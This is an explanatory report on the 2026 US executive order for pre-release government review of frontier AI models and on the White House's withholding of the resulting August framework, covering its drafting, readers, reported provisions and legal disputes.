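# How governments publish or withhold their frameworks for frontier AI models

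## What is a government framework for frontier AI, and which documents make it up?

A government framework for frontier AI is a written procedure that officials use to examine frontier models, usually before developers release them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Some governments publish their frameworks online. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has a framework that the White House has shown to no one outside government except selected companies.

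That framework began with Executive Order 14409 (the June order), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary procedure through which developers could let the government examine certain models early. On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished on time, but declined to describe the result (the August framework). The nonprofit Protect Democracy reports this remark in its *Complaint* (2026), which it filed in court to obtain the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request US agency records, subject to nine exemptions. The White House had still not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) on September 10. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration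 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration had declined to produce the key documents.

### Frontier models and covered frontier models

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress describes a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the best models of the day, so a model drops out of the category as others overtake it. The think tank puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the others building such models.

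The US government has had an official definition of a frontier model since 2024. That year's national security memorandum on AI defined it as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", judging by well-known public benchmarks or comparable tests, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum on June 5, 2026, three days after signing the June order, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The House Republican Policy Committee still used the same sentence, taken from guidance for the intelligence agencies, to explain the June order to members of Congress in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

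That definition works for a briefing but is too loose for a rule, because nobody can say exactly where "near" stops. Lawmakers have therefore looked for criteria they can measure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which LawAI examined in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, included a definition that required at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and high performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk. State laws in California, New York and Illinois use the amount of computing power, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). A developer can check such a threshold against its own records.

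Trump's June order instead created a category called the "covered frontier model". A model falls into this category if its cyber capability, roughly its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, crosses a set threshold. That threshold is classified, so a developer cannot tell from any public text whether its model counts. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for sorting systems by risk.

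The two terms overlap only partly. A model could lead the world in biology or persuasion and never become a covered frontier model, because the benchmark measures only cyber capability. Conversely, a specialised hacking system might qualify, because the June order applies the threshold to "an AI model" and doesn't require the model to be general-purpose.

### A framework beside a law, an order and a contract

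A voluntary framework sets out steps that a company may take with the government, and a company that ignores it breaks no rule. Congress can pass a law that compels companies to act and punishes those that refuse. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Senator Warner's bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would replace voluntary access with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, backed by penalties.

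An executive order is the president's binding written instruction to federal officials. It applies to private companies only to the extent that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president power over them. The June order includes the usual closing clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that felt badly treated during a review, or a hospital that failed to become a trusted partner, therefore could not sue under the order itself.

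Some documents are agreements between one agency and one company. They set the terms on which the company hands over particular models, and they create obligations only between the signatories. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it would receive major new models before and after public release, as the law firm Covington (2024) reported. (A memorandum of understanding is often looser than a contract, but it serves much the same purpose here.) The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, also tests models before deployment on a voluntary basis, and many of the other leading developers joined in 2026, according to a commentary from the James Madison Institute. Voluntary testing in the United States therefore began before the June order. In that order,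 Trump added a classified threshold, a central role for the NSA, and a formal role for outside organisations that get models early.

### Why governments want access before release

Outsiders usually get their first detailed account of a new model from its system card, the document in which the developer reports capabilities, tests and safeguards at release. By then the public, including criminals, may already be using the model. If officials then discover a danger, they have poor options. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but every customer who relies on it loses access. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

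In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with far stronger cyber abilities than its predecessors. The Center for American Progress says Mythos triggered the U.S. order in June. The House Republican Policy Committee, citing the World Economic Forum, warned that such models can find unknown software flaws and write working exploits for them with very little human help.

The same skill is useful to defenders. A bank or water utility that can run the model against its own systems some weeks before attackers get it can patch the vulnerabilities first. This is why the US scheme, under the June order, includes trusted partners as well as the government and the developer, who would be enough for a plain safety inspection. Trusted partners are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, chosen to receive a covered frontier model before general release.

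### Section 3 of the June order, clause by clause

The whole arrangement is based on Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which takes up less than a page in the Federal Register. It gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to do the work: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). They had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.

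Clause (a) requires the agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" that assesses the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They must also share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Cooley takes "maintain" to mean that the benchmark will change as models improve. That seems right, since a fixed test would soon cover either every new model or only old ones.

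The clause gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must first consult other officials. Read literally, the determination is the choice of threshold. Cooley reads the clause as also giving the director the decision on each model, as does the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The federation objects that one official would then both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. Its reading is plausible because the order names nobody else to make the individual decisions, but the text does not fully settle the matter, and the agencies could have divided the two jobs in the August framework.

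The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the benchmark slightly differently from the order. It says "industry may assess their models" against the benchmark, while the order has the government assess the models and share results at its discretion. Under the order, a company could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without seeing the test.

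Clause (b) deals with the framework. The agencies must design it "with AI developers", and it must make three things possible:

1. A developer can engage the government to find out whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply to this access.
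3. A developer can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

The agencies "shall" design the framework, while developers "would be able to" use it, so all the duties in clause (b) fall on officials.

The period of up to 30 days is the access window. A developer that offered the government only three days would still be within the order's wording. An earlier draft proposed 90 days and made the review mandatory, according to The Next Web. Protect Democracy describes the government's access in this window as "exclusive", but the order does not use that word. The trusted partners get access only after the government, but Section 3 does not stop a developer from letting an outside testing firm use the model during the window.

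Section 3 also has no instructions for what officials should do with the model once they have it. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a legal scholar's analysis in Just Security, had to rely on press reports for the purpose of this access, which was apparently to give officials time to find and fix vulnerabilities before the public gets the model. The model does not have to meet a set standard or get officials' approval. On paper, the window ends when the developer planned, regardless of what officials have found.

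Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights sees this as the end of a popular idea in Washington, an agency that would approve AI models as the FDA approves new medicines. The center adds that clause (a) nevertheless creates what a licensing system would need most, a government test for determining when a model has become dangerous. Just Security says Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement in this order anyway, because that takes a statute and the order invokes none.

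Clause (c) is also narrow, governing only how to read Section 3. Another part of the order expressly preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, in a directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide.

### Counting the 30 days

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered frontier model to trusted partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1. The government's access window runs back from the October date, so access can begin on September 1, which is 61 days before the public release. The trusted partners have the model for the last 31 of those days.

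Many reports count the 30 days back from the wrong date. California Insider told readers that companies would submit models "30 days before a full public release", and The Next Web counted from "release" without saying to whom. In the example, counting from full public release would start government access on October 2, a day after the trusted partners received the model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* correctly ends the 30 days at release to trusted partners. Just Security calls the public-release version mistaken, unless those who use it mean something unusual by "the public".

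The mistaken count makes the government's head start look half as long as it could be. It also hides the stage at which a few chosen organisations have a powerful model that their competitors lack.

The 61 days depend on the developer's plans, because the order sets no interval between release to trusted partners and release to the public. If the public release were on October 15, the government's head start would be 44 days. Just Security notes that a developer and the government might instead keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely. If a developer skipped the trusted partners, the order's wording would give no date to count from, although the natural reading would be 30 days before general release.

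Before September 1, the government must also decide that the model is a covered frontier model, and the order sets no timetable for that decision. It is unclear how the NSA would test a model in August if access begins only in September. Perhaps the developer runs the tests or grants some access early. A framework should give these details, which the order leaves out.

### What the order leaves undefined

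The Congressional Research Service, which prepares neutral briefings for members of Congress, described the order's gaps on July 9 in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order does not define a covered frontier model. It provides no new money and relies on existing appropriations. It also leaves unclear what resources the technical work, including building the benchmark, will need and which organisations should do it.

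The researchers also saw three ways a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. Taking part also has drawbacks. A company may face probing questions about its model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and a government store of such details would attract hackers.

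The other large gap concerns trusted partners. Fenwick warned businesses in June that the criteria for choosing them were undefined and could affect competition. Four months later, the Federation of American Scientists found no established criteria. Just Security notes that the order doesn't limit how long the partners' early access may last.

The Congressional Research Service wrote three weeks before the deadline, so the agencies may since have filled several of these gaps. A framework could easily define "trusted partner" or give the NSA a timetable, but only Congress can appropriate money.

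### Four layers, one of them secret by order

The US arrangement consists of four layers of documents, and much of the confusion about its secrecy comes from treating them as one.

| Layer | What it covers | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The June order | Instructions to agencies, the options that developers must have, the clause on licensing | Everyone |
| The August framework | The procedure for developers that take part | The government and selected companies |
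| The classified threshold | The cyber tests and the level at which a model becomes covered | Officials with clearance; developers may receive assessments |
| Agreements with single companies | The terms for one developer's models | The parties, unless they publish |

In US government, "classified" describes information that an official has formally marked as a national security matter and that only people with clearance may see. In the June order, Trump applied the word only to the benchmarking process, not to the framework in clause (b). He also did not require anyone to publish the framework, so the agencies could comply with all of Section 3 without releasing it.

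A government can leave an unclassified document unpublished for many reasons. The official who spoke to reporters on August 3 made this point, saying that unclassified status did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, the terms and the names of participants, but not the classified benchmarks. By the end of October, the government was citing national security among its grounds for withholding the framework, as Bot Mutiny reported in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). That made the government's position harder to reconcile with the official's remark.

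Agreements with single companies get the least attention. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI negotiated another private agreement in late June 2026, limiting its newest models to partners vetted by the government. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6, quoted by the Center for American Progress, partly supports this. The company said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. That confirms that the government made a request and OpenAI complied, but it is unknown whether they put anything in writing. If they did, the terms could go further than those of the August framework.

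## Who wrote the August framework, and who has been allowed to read it?

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the White House, ran the drafting of the August framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google edited a draft before the deadline. On August 4 officials showed the finished text to about a dozen companies, none of which seems to have left with a copy. The White House won't say who has seen it, so outsiders know about its readers mostly from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

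### The May draft

ONCD began talking to industry in late April, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. In one week it hosted a meeting for technology and cybersecurity companies and another for technology trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). At that point the office was discussing a narrower scheme, in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use.

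That same week, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a broader plan for an executive order on vetting all new models before release. One option was a formal government review. Some officials preferred to give the government first access to new models without the power to block them, according to New York Times reporting cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Their version is close to what Trump signed in June.

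By May 19 ONCD was briefing companies on a planned order, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Reflection AI. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) reported this, citing The Information. Two days later CNN reported that one draft gave the government 90 days with a model before release, and that some in the industry wanted about 14, in a story carried by New Kerala as *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026). CNN and Reuters described the scheme as voluntary. The Next Web described an earlier draft as mandatory, which may be true of some previous version but not of the one Trump was about to sign.

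### Trump withdraws the order, then signs a shorter one

The White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony on May 21, but Trump called it off hours beforehand. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it." He also said he didn't want to endanger the US lead over China, according to a Reuters report that PYMNTS cited.

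Accounts differ on who changed Trump's mind about the order. According to SiliconANGLE, Politico named Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as opponents of the order, and OpenAI as a supporter. In *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) wrote that Sacks and Zuckerberg played a key role in the lobbying. Musk publicly denied pressing for the delay.

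Officials were working on the text again within days. Bot Mutiny reported that the records ONCD later withheld from Protect Democracy include a seven-page draft order on AI security dated May 24. ONCD said the draft included discussion of legal authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. Trump signed the June order in private nine days after the date on the draft.

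BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences between the rejected May draft and the signed order. The signed order shortened the access window from 90 days to 30, and it added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom agencies had to consult, whereas the draft had them consult the director of NIST directly. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two texts as nearly identical.

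Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director who was once counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument, because the government would still decide what counts as a covered frontier model and help choose the trusted partners. The comparison supports his view, but cutting the window from 90 days to 30 was a real concession. Thirty days is much closer to the 14 that some companies wanted. A developer that releases a model every two months could not have given the government 90 days with each one unless officials examined two at once.

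### The agencies responsible

The June order formally gave the design work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), not to ONCD. Those three had to consult the White House Chief of Staff "through the National Cyber Director", which made the director, Sean Cairncross, an intermediary. They also had to consult the president's science adviser, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

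In practice, ONCD sent out the draft, hosted the briefing and later answered Protect Democracy's request for the records. Press accounts don't name the people who wrote the text, and the three lead agencies may have supplied much of it.

The division of labour followed a clash between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross, which Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Bessent complained in the spring that a top White House cyber official was responding too slowly to Mythos, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Axios also reported that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who has not usually handled AI policy day to day, was receptive to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. The order puts the Treasury first and has Wiles consulted through Cairncross.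 This looks like a compromise among the three, though that is an inference from the order's wording.

The arrangement gave a smaller role to the officials who had tested the most models. The Federation of American Scientists says a small group of national security actors is responsible for the benchmarking. CAISI, which already had testing agreements with developers, is only consulted, through NIST and the Commerce Secretary. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on August 12, reports that the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do even after the framework was complete. CISA was one of the agencies that Trump had told to design the framework.

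### Three companies edit the draft

At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that the government was negotiating voluntary standards with AI companies and might announce them within a week. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who gets access to new models in the United States and abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*.

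The work took four more weeks. On July 29, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed three unresolved issues: the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. Meanwhile, officials had started to act before the text was finished. The withheld records include messages to AI developers, the earliest dated June 25, that name trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model.

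During this period ONCD sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to the law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider. Only one of their requests has become public. Politico reported that the companies wanted to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed, as Campus Technology relayed. (In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results.)

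The three companies sent their edits jointly, so ONCD received a single position from the market leaders, although rivals might have been expected to disagree about some of the wording. No report says that Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia or any smaller developer had the same opportunity. A later Axios account says only that "industry" returned a marked-up draft, so the group may have been somewhat larger than three.

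### The statement of August 3 and the briefing of August 4

A White House official announced on Monday, August 3, that the framework was complete and said talks with industry about next steps were under way. The official also said the administration was dealing with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

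ONCD had already invited company staff to the White House for the next day. Five people told The Information that the meeting was to review the completed version. Another said the invitation mentioned next steps and an unspecified related event.

No official list of attendees is public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that Nvidia staff attended the meetings. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, was the first to report that Microsoft attended, and also mentioned unnamed smaller companies. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, gave further names. The newsletter SmarterX, which cites the New York Times on the framework, put the total at roughly a dozen.

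| Company | Who reported it at the August 4 briefing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forlini and Nolan in Fortune, Mitchell in the Daily Signal, SmarterX |
| Anthropic | Forlini and Nolan in Fortune, Mitchell in the Daily Signal, SmarterX |
| Google | Nolan in Fortune, Mitchell in the Daily Signal, SmarterX |
| Meta | Forlini and Nolan in Fortune, SmarterX |
| Nvidia | Axios, Forlini and Nolan in Fortune, SmarterX |
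| Microsoft | Forlini in Fortune, SmarterX |

The count of a dozen is higher than other reports suggest. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) also mentions a handful. Axios refers to "meetings", so there may have been several sessions, with a smaller group at the most important one, but nobody has confirmed this.

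Officials presented the document but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. The companies have essentially worked from memory since then. The seven-page document is short enough to read in one sitting, but a company lawyer can't go back to check whether a clause says "may" or "should". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are somewhat better placed because they presumably still have the draft they edited, although they can't be certain what changed afterwards. Much of the press coverage of the contents also depends on what attendees remember.

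The officials also told the companies that the text would stay private, but Semafor reported that the officials planned a public event later in August to promote it. Nolan wrote that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement. A week later, though, no participant had publicly described a final agreement, according to Campus Technology.

### Two conflicts in the reporting

On August 4, before the briefing, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had "yet to see details of the framework". A day earlier, Axios had reported that three of the four had commented on a draft.

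The two stories are consistent if Semafor's sources meant the final version. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would then have seen a draft but not the finished text, and Meta would have seen neither. Alternatively, the people who spoke to Semafor may not have known what colleagues at their companies had edited. Either way, the evidence that the three companies saw a draft is strong, because Axios and Politico both reported it, and Politico's account includes a specific request and the government's answer.

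Reporters also disagreed on whether the text was finished. On August 4, Forlini called it the "current draft" and said it was unclear whether officials had finalised it. Gizmodo's *Trump Admin Has the Concept of a Plan for AI Safety Rules* called it a "preliminary draft". SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) said companies would review "a draft", but cited The Information, whose own story says "completed version". Of the three who called it a draft, only Forlini had her own sources, since Gizmodo and SiliconANGLE were summarising other outlets' work.

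ONCD's list of withheld records supports the White House's account. It includes a Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31, the day before the deadline. Bot Mutiny's account of the list calls the May 24 order a draft but does not use that word for the framework.

Mitchell's sources suggest where the confusion came from. Some people in the industry felt that officials had given them little guidance on how the framework would work. Others said this was because the framework would keep changing as the technology developed. Officials had most likely finished a version by the deadline and expected to revise it. Whether that version counts as a draft or a final decision matters in court, because FOIA gives an agency more room to withhold drafts.

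### Who has not read it

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that companies ONCD didn't invite have not seen the text, and that many with less advanced systems will probably stay outside the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Nvidia is the clearest exception. Mitchell describes it as a top US developer of open-weight models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Bessent and the Commerce Secretary the week before the briefing. The August reports don't name Reflection AI, which attended the May briefing on the order, but it could be one of Forlini's unnamed smaller companies.

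The scheme is voluntary, and people in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not offer their models because they don't know enough about what they would be agreeing to.

Outside researchers have had no access either. Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a FOIA request for a copy. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know". Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in early September to publish the framework. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) notes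 that the public has no official list of the participating companies and no explanation of the legal basis.

Less is known about allied governments. The European Union declined to comment to Axios and the United Kingdom did not respond to several requests, so it is unclear whether either has seen the text. Both have good reason to want it. Britain's AI Security Institute was running its own cyber evaluations of Anthropic and OpenAI models in July, and Axios could not establish whether a foreign government can become a trusted partner.

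It is also unclear whether Congress has received a copy. The June order doesn't require the agencies to send the framework to any committee, and reports on the August 4 briefing don't mention lawmakers or their staff. Axios counted policymakers among the people left guessing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership, called it "disappointing" that the White House had blocked public release. Her complaint was about public release, so it doesn't rule out that some members received a copy privately.

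### Why there was no public comment period

The June order accounts for most of this, because Trump did not ask the agencies to hear from anyone outside government except AI developers. The deadline also left little time for public comment, since a federal comment period often takes 30 to 60 days before officials read the replies. Forlini wrote that it was unclear whether the administration kept the process closed for national security reasons, because it did not want input from outside researchers, or for some other reason.

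Governments can seek public comment even on voluntary frameworks. NIST did so on two drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework before publishing the final version in January 2023. That process took about a year and a half, far longer than a 60-day deadline allows.

Federal law probably did not require a comment period. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments before they adopt a binding rule. The act exempts general statements of policy, rules about an agency's own procedure, and matters involving a military or foreign affairs function. The framework looks like a statement of policy because developers can ignore it without penalty, and the NSA's role would also let the government invoke the military exemption.

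The government's position is weaker if the framework is voluntary in name only. Courts look at how an agency uses a document as well as what the agency calls it. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a guidance document because the Environmental Protection Agency was treating it as binding and had never put it through notice and comment. If officials made a developer complete the review before releasing a model, the developer could make a similar argument. It would have to be willing to sue the officials who were examining its models, and it would have to show that an agency had issued the framework, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president.

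The companies' joint edits also raise a question under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which generally requires a charter, open meetings and public records when officials set up or use a group of outsiders to get collective advice. Three companies that submit one set of edits look a little like such a group, but courts have read the act narrowly. In 2005 the same appeals court ruled for Vice President Dick Cheney in a case about his energy task force because the plaintiffs had not shown that industry participants had a vote or a veto. A challenge to the August framework would face the same test. The White House granted the companies' request on A/B testing, but there is no sign that it needed their consent to the rest.

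## What is known about what the August framework says?

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people who attended the August 4 briefing or heard about it from colleagues. They described about a dozen provisions to reporters, nearly all in the first two days. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account. Three people confirmed one important part of it, the exclusion of open models, to Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Some weeks later, Axios learned that the text has no process for public incident reports.

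No outlet appears to have reported another provision since then. The only new information came on October 30, when the government gave Protect Democracy an index of the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny, the index describes how officials have cleared trusted partners but does not indicate what the framework requires of developers.

| Provision | Reported content | Kind of source |
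|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | The public order; a White House official, speaking for the administration but unnamed |
| Access window | Up to 30 days | The public order; several anonymous sources |
| Definition of a covered model | Closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Several anonymous sources |
| How a developer recognises one | It knows when it is making one | One anonymous source |
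| Open-weight models | Excluded, though officials are considering adding them | Several anonymous sources |
| Open models after release | Nothing in the framework restricts them | Several anonymous sources |
| Employees' access during the review | Limited | Anonymous sources, number not given |
| Storage | High-security environments | Anonymous sources, number not given |
| Access logs | Detailed records of who uses the model | Anonymous sources, number not given |
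| Reviewers | Various officials, with no single office in charge | Anonymous sources, number not given |
| Version to submit | As close to public release as possible | Several anonymous sources, describing advice to companies |
| A/B tests | Companies can keep running them during development | A Politico report |
| Trusted partners | Officials clear names that derive from confidential customer lists | The government's index of withheld records |
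| Public incident reports | No process | Several anonymous sources |

The rows on employees, storage and logs all come from one Axios story. Nolan repeats the limit on employees but credits Axios, so this is not independent confirmation. The exclusion of open models is better supported, because Axios, Politico, Fortune and the Daily Signal each cited sources for it, though some of those sources may be the same people.

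### A definition without definitions

Under the reported definition, a covered model has state-of-the-art capabilities, presents national security risks, and is closed-source, meaning that its developer does not let others download it. Axios' sources said the framework doesn't clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks, and a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan the same.

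"State of the art" might mean the single best model on some test or any of the leading half-dozen. A developer whose new model trails a rival's by a few points couldn't tell whether its model counted. "National security risks" might mean hacking alone, or it might include help with biological weapons. "Closed-source" is also unclear, because a model whose developer intends to publish its parameters on launch day is still closed during the access window. The exclusion of open models must therefore depend on the company's plans, which may change.

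One source described the framework more bluntly to Axios for *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, saying that the government is telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model, and "that's basically how it works". This is one person's summary of a document that attendees could not take home, and the source may have been exasperated, but it agrees with the other accounts. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer under the Bush administration, told Mitchell that no one has a great understanding of what will put a model in the "penalty box", although nothing indicates that she had seen the text.

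An informal understanding like this could work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have been talking to officials about individual models for months. It is of very little use to a company near the frontier that has no such contacts.

### How the definition fits the classified threshold

Under the June order, a model becomes a covered frontier model when it crosses a classified threshold of cyber capability. The reported definition includes no score and does not mention cyber capability.

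The two could fit together as a screen and a test. The definition would tell companies which models to bring to the government, and the classified benchmark would settle whether each one counts. The order provides for such a step, since it lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered. A loose definition would then do little harm, because a company that guessed wrong would merely submit a model that turned out to fall below the threshold. (A company that guessed wrong in the other direction would never submit the model, which is worse.)

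"National security risks" may also be an unclassified stand-in for the threshold. Officials could not print the real figure in a document for company staff who lack clearance, so they may have used a general phrase and left the NSA to apply the actual number.

On either reading, some models would get different answers from the two texts:

- A closed model that leads the world in biology but is mediocre at hacking falls below the order's threshold. Under the reported definition it could well be covered.
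- An open-weight model that is excellent at hacking crosses the order's threshold, which applies to any "AI model". The reported definition leaves it out.
- A closed model that can still write dangerous exploits, but which rivals have overtaken, stays above a fixed threshold and is no longer state of the art. This conflict shrinks if the NSA keeps raising the threshold, as Cooley expects.

The order outranks a document agencies wrote to carry it out, so the biology model could not become a covered frontier model under the order. Officials could still ask to see the model, and the developer could agree. The open-weight case is more awkward because the order refers to "AI developers" without distinguishing between open and closed ones, yet the agencies seem to have offered the procedure to only some of them.

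The screen-and-test reading seems the more likely of the two, though nobody who has read the text has confirmed it. Under that reading, the public order and the leaked definition serve different purposes. It would also explain why three companies that edited a draft were apparently content with such vague terms.

### Why open models are outside

Politico's sources said the framework would focus on the top-tier products of US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Dahlkamp and colleagues add that open models are not yet as capable as those products, which makes it reasonable not to start with open models.

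Many of the best open models come from Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. Another source pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a scheme that depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill has no influence over these developers. That is a good explanation for leaving out Chinese models, but not for leaving out American open-weight developers such as Nvidia, whose staff were at the briefing and who could take part if they wished.

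The framework also has a clause under which nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers have released them. The protection is fairly narrow. It governs how to read the framework and does not bind agencies that act under other powers. For example, the Commerce Department has considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would cut off US access to their models without a licence, and the clause would not prevent this. Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering adding open-weight models. They could do so without changing the clause, because the review would come before release and the clause only covers released models.

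People disagree about who gains from the exclusion. Some of the people Nolan describes expect it to help companies that are trying to catch up, since they will face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the policy could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The size of any such effect depends on whether customers find out which models have been reviewed. The government publishes no list, so for now customers would have to learn this from developers or the press.

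A more basic problem with leaving out open models is that nobody can recall a model after its weights are released, so an early review would be worth more for open models than for any others. The exclusion is defensible only while open models remain well behind closed ones in the capabilities that worry the government.

### How the government would handle a model

Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but did not specify whose employees. Nolan takes the phrase to mean that the developer's own staff might be restricted from using the model while the government evaluates it. That would be a major provision because companies often use a model internally for months before release. Nolan notes that many earlier governance proposals overlooked this internal use.

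The phrase more likely refers to government staff. The order makes government access subject to protections against "insider-risk", here the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or misuses the model. Limits on who may use it, secure storage and detailed logs are the usual ways to reduce that danger. Nolan's reading is also hard to reconcile with the concession on A/B tests, which the companies wanted so that they could continue development without interruption. They could hardly do that if their engineers lost access for a month.

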